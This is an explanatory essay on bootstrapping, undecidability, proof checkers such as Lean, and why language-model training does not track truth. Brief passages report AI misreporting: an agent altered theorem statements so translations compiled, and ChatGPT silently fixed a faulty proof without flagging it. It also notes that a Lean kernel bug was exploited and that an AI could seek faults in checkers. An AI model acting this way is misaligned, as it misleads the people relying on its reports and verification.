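Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, the beliefs about the cup are justified, and so is what follows from them. He also saw that this is unsatisfying, because a believer in crystal balls can likewise argue that if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. Thomas Reid had made a similar point in the eighteenth century, when he said it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

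### A gauge with a perfect record

Jonathan Vogel turned this worry into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. His example is Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, although she has no idea whether it is reliable. David James Barnett adds that she has no other information about the fuel, since she can't, for example, see into the tank and doesn't remember filling it.

Roxanne decides to test the gauge. Every day she notes the reading, forms a belief about the tank from that reading, and compares the two. In Vogel's story the gauge is accurate, but the method would give the same result if the needle were stuck at half:

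| Day | Fuel in the tank | Gauge reading | Roxanne's belief about the tank | Her verdict on the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Half | Half full | Correct |
| 2 | Three-quarters | Half | Half full | Correct |
| 3 | Half | Half | Half full | Correct |
| 4 | One quarter | Half | Half full | Correct |

If Roxanne checks a gauge only against its own readings, it will have ten correct readings out of ten after ten days, whether it is reliable or broken. In probability theory, evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's mind. If Roxanne thought at the start that there was a 50 per cent chance that the gauge worked, she should still think so on day ten.

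Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. It is a problem for reliabilism because, when the gauge is accurate, every step Roxanne takes is reliable. She reads the dial correctly, her beliefs about the tank are true, and generalising from many cases is normally a good way to reason. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she comes to know the gauge is reliable just by looking at it. Vogel concluded from this that reliabilism is false.

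Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the bootstrapping problem extends well beyond reliabilism, because any theory permits bootstrapping if it lets people learn from a source before they know the source is reliable. *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* makes this point about dogmatic foundationalism, which, like reliabilism, lets people learn from a perceptual experience without being in a position to know that it is reliable.

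Coherentists face the same problem. James Van Cleve pointed out that they can come to know that a source is reliable by exactly the same steps. The only difference is that Roxanne's premises and conclusion become knowledge at the same moment, once they fit together.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. "Animal" knowledge needs only a true belief from a reliable source, while "reflective" knowledge also needs a coherent view of why that source is reliable. Roxanne would lack reflective knowledge on day one. But she could get it by day ten with the same notebook, so the distinction doesn't remove the problem.

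Roxanne's test fails if nobody can learn anything from a source until they know, independently, that it is reliable. But that assumption also forced Sextus's opponents to argue in a circle. Most philosophers would rather make knowledge too easy than impossible, so they reject the assumption and have to find another explanation of what is wrong with Roxanne's test.

### Checks that can fail

Roxanne could check the gauge by lowering an accurate measuring rod into the tank each morning. Suppose a working gauge always agrees with the rod, while a broken one shows one of four levels at random, and so agrees a quarter of the time. The chance that a broken gauge agrees ten times in a row is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Roxanne began 50 per cent confident that the gauge works, so after ten agreements she can be almost certain.

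This depends on the rod being independent of the gauge. If the manufacturer had marked the rod by copying the gauge's readings, the two would always agree, and their agreement would be no better evidence than her notebook.

It also depends on her having some reason to trust the rod. She might have tested it with measured cans of fuel, and tested the cans with a set of scales. This fully answers the bootstrapping problem for instruments, because there is always something else to check them against. But the chain of checks ends with somebody looking at a scale, remembering a number and doing a sum. Perception, memory and reasoning can check one another to some extent, but nobody can use an instrument to check all three without relying on them.

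Many philosophers accept that some circularity is harmless. One suggestion is that circular arguments fail only as a way of persuading people who already doubt the source, because they will also doubt the premises. Michael Bergmann applies this to a person's own doubts. Someone with reason to distrust their colour vision can't restore their confidence by looking at more colours, but someone without such a reason doesn't need their confidence restored.

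The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation is incomplete, because Roxanne's test is useless even though she doesn't doubt her gauge. She just doesn't know whether it works.

Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about any matter, including its own reliability, so he considers the circularity a distraction. In his view, Roxanne had already made her mistake when she used an untested gauge to decide how much fuel she had. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also looks for a more general fault and rejects recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge as genuine. Barnett's account explains the gauge case well but leaves open what makes a source questionable, and a sceptic will say that all sources are questionable.

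A more useful idea is that a good test must be able to reject a false claim. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held that a person knows a claim is true only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Roxanne, who checks her gauge only against its own readings, fails this condition because she would have trusted the gauge even if it were broken.

Trust in eyesight may be easier to justify. Alvin Goldman suggests that if eyesight were unreliable, its errors would most likely be random. We would see a cup on the table, then nothing, then a shoe, and we would soon stop trusting our eyes. Checking eyesight by looking again is circular, but it could have revealed such errors, and it didn't.

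The same is true of another test Roxanne could do. If she watched the gauge for a minute in a parked car and the needle jumped about, she would know something was wrong, but a steady needle wouldn't show that the gauge was right, because it might be stuck. Self-checks like this catch erratic errors but miss consistent ones. For example, if our eyes misled us in the same way every time, we couldn't discover it by looking again.

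However, Dretske and Nozick's condition is too strict to require of all knowledge. Vogel found cases of ordinary inductive knowledge that fail it. The condition works better as advice about tests than as a definition of knowledge.

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some propositions must be exempt from doubt for inquiry to proceed, as hinges must stay put for a door to turn. Crispin Wright develops this into the view that we are entitled to assume our senses are reliable, without evidence, because we could not inquire otherwise. Duncan Pritchard objects that this gives us a practical reason to rely on our senses but no reason to think they are reliable. Sceptics such as Sextus, who ate when he was hungry, can accept the practical reason and still doubt that the senses are reliable.

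### Tests that can be corrected

None of these replies refutes the sceptic, and perhaps nothing could. But the sceptic's arguments rule out only a test with no independent support, whether people justify it by applying it to itself or by citing only its own record. People could still build a test from claims they already accept, use it where they have another way to check the facts, and revise it when the results conflict.

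Early physicists faced this problem with thermometers. They had no list of true temperatures to compare readings with, and touch was a poor guide. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed well, so Regnault preferred them.

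He had found a fault in the competing thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He hadn't shown that air thermometers were accurate, because they might all have shared an error. People now use thermometers to correct the sense of touch they first relied on to judge what was hot.

Tests like this have limits that an oracle wouldn't have. They can't settle an argument with someone who rejects the claims they start from. Their record also covers only what somebody has checked. Roxanne can use her measuring rod to show that her fuel gauge works, but not whether her oil pressure gauge does.

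## Is there an algorithm for truth in logic and mathematics?

In the 1930s, logicians proved that no algorithm can separate all the true claims about whole numbers from the false ones. This holds even though mathematics seems the easiest subject for such an algorithm, since its claims are usually definite and can be checked without observing the world. Computers can do the more modest task of checking proofs, and in 2026 this was enough to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

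### Proofs, provability and truth

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check a proposed proof line by line, and it always finishes. Logicians call an algorithm a decision procedure if it halts with the correct yes-or-no answer for every question of a given kind, and they call that kind of question decidable.

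Finding out whether a claim has a proof is harder. A program can generate every possible text in order of length and check whether each one proves the claim. If a proof exists, the program eventually finds it. If none exists, it searches forever, and someone watching can't tell whether a proof is about to turn up.

Truth in arithmetic concerns sentences about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that use only addition, multiplication, equality and logical words such as "not", "and" and "every". One example is "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." It is true if there are no exceptions, whether or not anyone can prove it from a particular set of axioms.

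| Question | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| Is this text a correct proof? | Always answer yes or no |
| Does this claim have a proof from these axioms? | Find the proof if there is one, but possibly run forever if there isn't |
| Is this claim about whole numbers true? | Neither of these, for claims in general |

### Why no algorithm decides arithmetic

The last row of the table follows from a result Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D stops.

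When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

No procedure can decide every sentence of arithmetic, because it could also be used to decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. At each moment of a program's run, the computer's memory holds a finite pattern, which we can write as a number. A run that stops is a finite list of these patterns, which we can encode as a single number. Kurt Gödel had shown how to describe such lists using only addition and multiplication. So for any program, we can write a sentence of arithmetic that means "there is a number that encodes a complete run of this program", and this sentence is true exactly when the program stops.

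No program can list all the truths of arithmetic either. For every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation is true, so if a program could list all the truths, we could determine whether any sentence is true by waiting until it or its negation appeared.

This also shows that proof can't establish every truth of arithmetic. A program can list everything that follows from a set of axioms. If the axioms prove only truths, that list must leave some truths out, because no program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Kennedy gives several proofs of Gödel's result, including one from the halting problem.

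### The liar sentence and Gödel's theorems

Alfred Tarski found a related limit through the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is false". Suppose we give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, and some formula True(*x*) of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Using a technique of Gödel's, we could construct a sentence L that is true if and only if True(*x*) fails for L's own code number. L would then be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction. So no formula of arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic.

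A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. The same difficulty affects any truth sorter that has to judge claims about its own verdicts. An example is the claim "the sorter will not label this claim true". The claim is false if the sorter labels it true and true if the sorter labels it false, so either label is an error. If the sorter abstains, it avoids the error but misses a true claim.

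Unlike truth, provability from a given set of axioms can be defined in arithmetic. Gödel used this in 1931 to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof from these axioms". If G had a proof, the axioms would prove both G and that G has a proof, which is a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true.

Gödel's first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any consistent system that contains a little arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that sentence as an axiom settles it, but the enlarged system has another sentence it can't settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls these systems "essentially incomplete". Even Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms, is essentially incomplete.

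The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the system can itself carry out the argument above, that G has no proof if the axioms are consistent. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent system can't do. For example, a program could work through every proof from the axioms of set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. If those axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but the axioms can't prove that it will.

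### Theories with a decision procedure

Some parts of mathematics do have an algorithm that correctly decides whether any given statement is true. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found one for arithmetic without multiplication. His theory can still express claims such as "every number is either even or odd", because "*x* is even" means that *x* = *y* + *y* for some *y*. But without multiplication it can't describe the run of an arbitrary program, so the argument from the halting problem doesn't apply.

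A decision procedure can take too long to be practical. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps for some sentences of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were 0.1, a sentence of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸, which is more than any computer will ever perform. This is a worst case, though, and programs that check software routinely settle simpler sentences of this kind in a fraction of a second.

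Tarski found a decision procedure for the algebra of real numbers, including multiplication. It repeatedly replaces claims about unknown numbers with equivalent claims that don't mention them, until only arithmetic and comparisons remain. For example, "there is a real number *x* with *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" becomes "*b*² is at least 4*c*". Much of school geometry is decidable too, because coordinates turn it into algebra.

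Truth is easier to decide for the real numbers than for the whole numbers, even though the reals include the whole numbers, because no formula in this algebra means "*x* is a whole number". The claims that cause trouble therefore can't be stated in it. Still, the number of steps in George Collins's 1975 method can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. James Davenport and Joos Heintz showed in 1988 that any method that removes the unknowns in this way will sometimes be that slow.

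### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Another response is to have a system assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, instead of judging them true or false. Under Tarski's theorem, a language cannot describe its own truth exactly. But in 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small.

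Their condition is that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. Consider a probabilistic liar, "this sentence has a probability below 0.5". If the system assigns it 0.3, it must assign probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5. That claim implies the sentence, so the system should have assigned the sentence 1 as well, which is a contradiction. If the system assigns it 0.7, the same reasoning requires it to assign the sentence 0. The only value left is 0.5. The system can then assign probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can never rule out that the probability is slightly below 0.5, so no contradiction arises.

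This is an elegant way to avoid the liar paradox, but it can't be used to sort true claims from false ones. The four proved that suitable probabilities exist, but no algorithm could calculate them. The system also leaves the liar sentence undecided, although an outsider can see that it is false because its probability is 0.5 and not below 0.5.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, provides an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences in logic and mathematics. It treats each sentence as a share in a market. The share pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the sentence's probability. A theorem prover slowly works out which sentences must be true or false. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

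This condition has many consequences. Suppose a program quickly prints a series of sentences that all have proofs, but extremely long ones. A trader who noticed the pattern could profit by buying cheap shares in each new sentence, so the algorithm has to learn to price those shares near a dollar long before the theorem prover reaches the sentences. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, a share in "this digit is a 7" should cost about 10 cents.

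Logical induction assigns each sentence a probability that approaches 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. Sentences that the axioms can't settle get probabilities that settle strictly between 0 and 1, even though many of them are true or false in arithmetic. Logical induction therefore doesn't get around Gödel's theorem. It is also far too slow to run on anything interesting, and it gives no useful limit on how long any particular probability will take to become reasonable. Its value is in describing what good guessing about mathematics would look like.

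### Proof checkers

Mathematicians who want certainty use proof checkers, programs that verify formal proofs. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. This design suits AI well because a model can find a proof by luck, by analogy or after a thousand failed attempts, and the method doesn't matter if the kernel accepts the proof.

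Until recently, people had to write these formal proofs by hand. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls. It took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly this changed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on a formal proof of the same theorem, congratulated the company in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026).

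Checking a proof of that size still takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

AI also produced new mathematics faster than any group of referees could check it. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

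Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors. Hardly anyone had had time to read the other papers without code, so we can't tell from three withdrawals in a day how many errors remain in them.

### Proving the right statement

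Code that passes the checker may not prove what the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had said only that it was sharing formal versions of many of the proofs and would add more.

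Even a short statement can be formalized incorrectly. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example: a theorem about the largest value of a function fails because the formal version allows the function's domain to be empty. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of machine translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

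If a mistake in stating a theorem makes it false, nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. For example, if somebody accidentally required the exponent in Fermat's Last Theorem to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be trivially true because no such exponent exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

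Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations go wrong by having an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the disputed translations were wrong. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and try again greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the additional translations were judged unfaithful, often because the agent had fixed an error by changing the theorem.

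Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. Other checks found only four real translation errors among the 54 it rejected, so the judge was a bigger source of error than the translators. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review and so judged some of its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review method against human labels.

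In advanced mathematics, even reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Buzzard, the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof does test the statement, because if a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the classification would most likely have been false and Axiom could not have proved it.

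A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT corrected the factors without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the proof. A reader who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been misled.

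Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to control an estimate, while the closest step in the Lean code uses five and proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but say the paper's own argument needs the usual peer review.

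They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. This means no translator can always be right, but the proof concerns the worst case, and results from newer models suggest that ordinary textbook statements are much easier.

### The axioms and the checker

When a kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, so it is true if the axioms are true. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust Lean's axioms. Hales cites work from 1997 showing that ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of this type theory can be translated back into set theory extended with assumptions about very large infinite sets. So if mathematicians trust the extended set theory, they have reason to trust the type theory. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, neither system can prove its own consistency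 if it is consistent.

A consistent set of axioms can still prove false statements. Suppose the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and add the claim that they are inconsistent. The new axiom is false, but the enlarged system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof from the original axioms that they are consistent, and they can't prove that. A proof checker using the enlarged system could check every step correctly and still certify a false statement.

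The checker can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace *n* with 3*n* + 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to their post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

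A fault like this is serious because anything follows from a contradiction. The release notes from Lean (2026) explain that a malicious program could have used it to get any theorem accepted. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this fault but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running several checkers makes an accidental error very unlikely to survive, but it gives less protection against an AI system that is looking for faults in all of them.

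### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge hadn't mastered large parts of the argument himself.

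Mathematicians certified the proof within a day, without anybody reading it. According to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they dealt with each possible failure separately:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before this proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
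- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming set theory.

A more traditional proof, posted the same day by Ravi Vakil of Stanford, fared worse. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours of its release several people had found problems in it using AI models.

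Alpöge's proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Mathematicians want an explanation too, and Alpöge expects to simplify the argument a great deal. But separating true claims from false ones only requires knowing whether the hypothesis is true, and that result is about as reliable as anything people know.

### Do these theorems show that AI cannot know the truth?

People sometimes argue that a computer can't know truth because truth is uncomputable. Sergia's *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?* offers an intuitive version of this argument, that if the truths of much simpler theories are uncomputable, as those of set theory are, then a language model that is given more and more true statements will only memorise them and fail on new ones.

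Sergia wonders whether leaving out the axiom of induction, which lets mathematicians prove that something holds for every whole number, would make a theory simple enough for an algorithm to decide. It would not, because Robinson arithmetic has no induction axiom and is still undecidable. Presburger arithmetic, which allows induction, is decidable. The undecidability comes from combining addition with multiplication.

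The larger mistake is to go from "no algorithm is right about every claim" to "no algorithm is right about new claims". The simple program that searches through all possible proofs is a counterexample. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a falsehood, and given enough time it finds every provable theorem, including those nobody has thought of yet. Claude can't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, because there wasn't one. (How well a system can learn truth from examples is a separate question.)

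The argument also applies to people, who can't decide every claim about whole numbers either. Nobody has a method for doing so, and if somebody wrote one down as a set of definite rules, a computer could follow them. Anyone who claims that humans have an advantage over machines here would have to show that human mathematicians do something no algorithm can do.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to show in 1961 that the human mind must be more than any formal system, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. They argued that for any consistent formal system, a person can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the system can't prove it.

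But a person can see that G is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's argument shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. People aren't especially good at judging consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume of his work was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his system contained a contradiction. If some formal system did describe everything a human mathematician could prove, it would be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think the mathematician could tell whether it was consistent.

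C. H. Whiteley made the point more briefly in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so. The sentence works the same way as the claim about the sorter's own verdict, and Lucas's inability to assert it doesn't show that other people's minds work in a fundamentally different way from his.

These theorems also have little to do with the mistakes that make people want a procedure for separating true claims from false ones. When a chatbot invents a court case, a clerk could find out whether the case exists by checking the court's records, so the mistake isn't due to undecidability. A proof checker couldn't find this out unless someone first gave it those records as axioms.

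## Why does learning to predict text not give a model a test of truth?

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, even though their models have usually been trained on thousands of real ones. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the words that people wrote, whether or not those people were right.

### What the training formula measures

The pieces of text that a language model predicts are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. To get the probability of a whole text, the model multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts its internal numbers, θ, to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

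*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*_θ(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *w*ᵢ is the next token in the training text, *p*_θ is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over every token in the corpus. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that it gave 10 per cent adds 2.30.

The training formula contains tokens and probabilities but no term for whether a sentence is true. If somebody replaced every date in the corpus with a wrong one, the same formula would reward the model for predicting the wrong dates.

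The lack of a truth test often doesn't matter, because people mostly write true things about simple subjects. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, gives the example "The capital of France is", where the most probable next word is also correct. The lack of a test becomes a problem when the most probable continuation is false.

### A popular myth in a small corpus

Mácha gives the example of the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, which appears in print much more often than the fact that they use all of it.

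Suppose a tiny corpus has 100 sentences about how much of the brain people use. They come from novels and textbooks, in these invented numbers:

| Source | "Ten per cent" | "All of it" | Best probability for "ten per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 78 | 2 | 97.5% |
| Textbooks | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Both together | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A model that can't distinguish the sources does best by giving the myth a probability of 80 per cent, which is the myth's share of the corpus. Its average loss on the words that complete these sentences is then about 0.50. A model that had somehow identified the myth as false and gave it only 10 per cent would have a loss of about 1.86, so training would push it back towards the myth.

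If the context shows where a sentence comes from, the best prediction depends on the source. For a sentence about how much of their brains people use, the model should predict "ten per cent" almost every time in a novel and "all of it" in a textbook, although the fact is the same in both cases. By the standard of its training, completing the novel's sentence with the myth is correct, and completing it with the truth is usually a mistake.

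Telling the model to continue only textbooks doesn't help much. An astronomy textbook from 1995 will list Pluto as the ninth planet, so predicting its text correctly means repeating that claim.

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a test of this problem with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model they tried answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if larger models are better at reproducing what people write.

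Post-training has since reduced such errors. They are probably the easiest falsehoods to remove, because people have already written corrections to well-known myths, and developers can train a model to prefer them. Invented citations are harder to remove, because nobody has published corrections to them. TruthfulQA is also less informative than it was in 2021, since its questions and answers are public and newer models may have trained on them.

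### Errors from a corpus without errors

A model that fits its training text well will still produce some kinds of falsehood, even if that text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with sorting valid text from errors. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from *V*. They then imagine a quiz called "Is it valid?" Half of its items are valid texts sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The test-taker must label each item as valid or an error, which is what a procedure for separating true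 claims from false ones would have to do.

Any language model can take this quiz without extra training. It calls a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise calls it an error. The theorem says that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The terms mean the following:

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
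- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it rates above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

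Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of the quiz wrong, there are 100 erroneous texts for every valid one, and δ is zero. Then at least 19 per cent of what it writes is false (2 × 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19).

The model can get a quiz item wrong in two ways. First, it can rate an error above the threshold. The model then writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing errors as to its rate of wrong quiz answers.

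Second, the model can give a valid text a probability below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30 per cent of the training distribution, and so 15 per cent of the quiz. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold also make up 30 per cent of the model's output. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30 per cent must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 15 per cent in the quiz.

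Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced its high-rated texts too often, scaling their probabilities down a little would reduce the loss, so training would normally have done that already.

The theorem also implies that a well-calibrated model that rarely wrote falsehoods would do well on the quiz, so its probabilities could be used to separate true claims from false ones. But the theorem assumes that the errors in the quiz are random and that the corpus contains no errors. In a real corpus, a popular myth can have a higher probability than the truth, and the threshold would then accept the myth and reject the correction.

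### Facts that appear only once

A model can easily learn to tell valid texts from invalid ones when the valid ones follow a pattern, as correct spelling does. It has no way to do this for arbitrary facts it has never seen, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from their name.

Kalai and colleagues show how common such errors must be, using an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the bird sightings recorded in a garden are of species seen there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called the singleton rate, indicates how many facts are missing from the data.

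For birthdays written in a fixed format, the bound is

err ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate and *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99 per cent probability. Suppose the data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If δ is zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so at least 18 per cent of the model's answers about birthdays will be wrong.

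The model could avoid this by saying "I don't know" when it doesn't know someone's birthday. But its training text usually gives a date, so a model that matches the text will usually give one too, and a random date is right about once in 365 tries. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since the theorem already covers text that includes them.

The theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate for facts that appear many times. If the singleton rate is zero, the bound is zero or below. The rate is nearly zero for the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong.

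### Why it isn't about the next word

The proof applies to any system that tries to match the distribution of a body of text, even one that produces a whole page at once. It therefore doesn't rely on a common explanation for hallucination, which is that a model produces one word at a time and may start a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no good way to finish it. That can happen, but Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time.

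The proof depends on the model matching the distribution of the text. A system that looked up questions in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, as long as the database was right. But it would be a terrible model of human writing, and its δ would be large. The theorem applies to models straight out of pretraining, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every AI system. Developers can use post-training to move a model away from the distribution of the text.

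### Grading that rewards guesses

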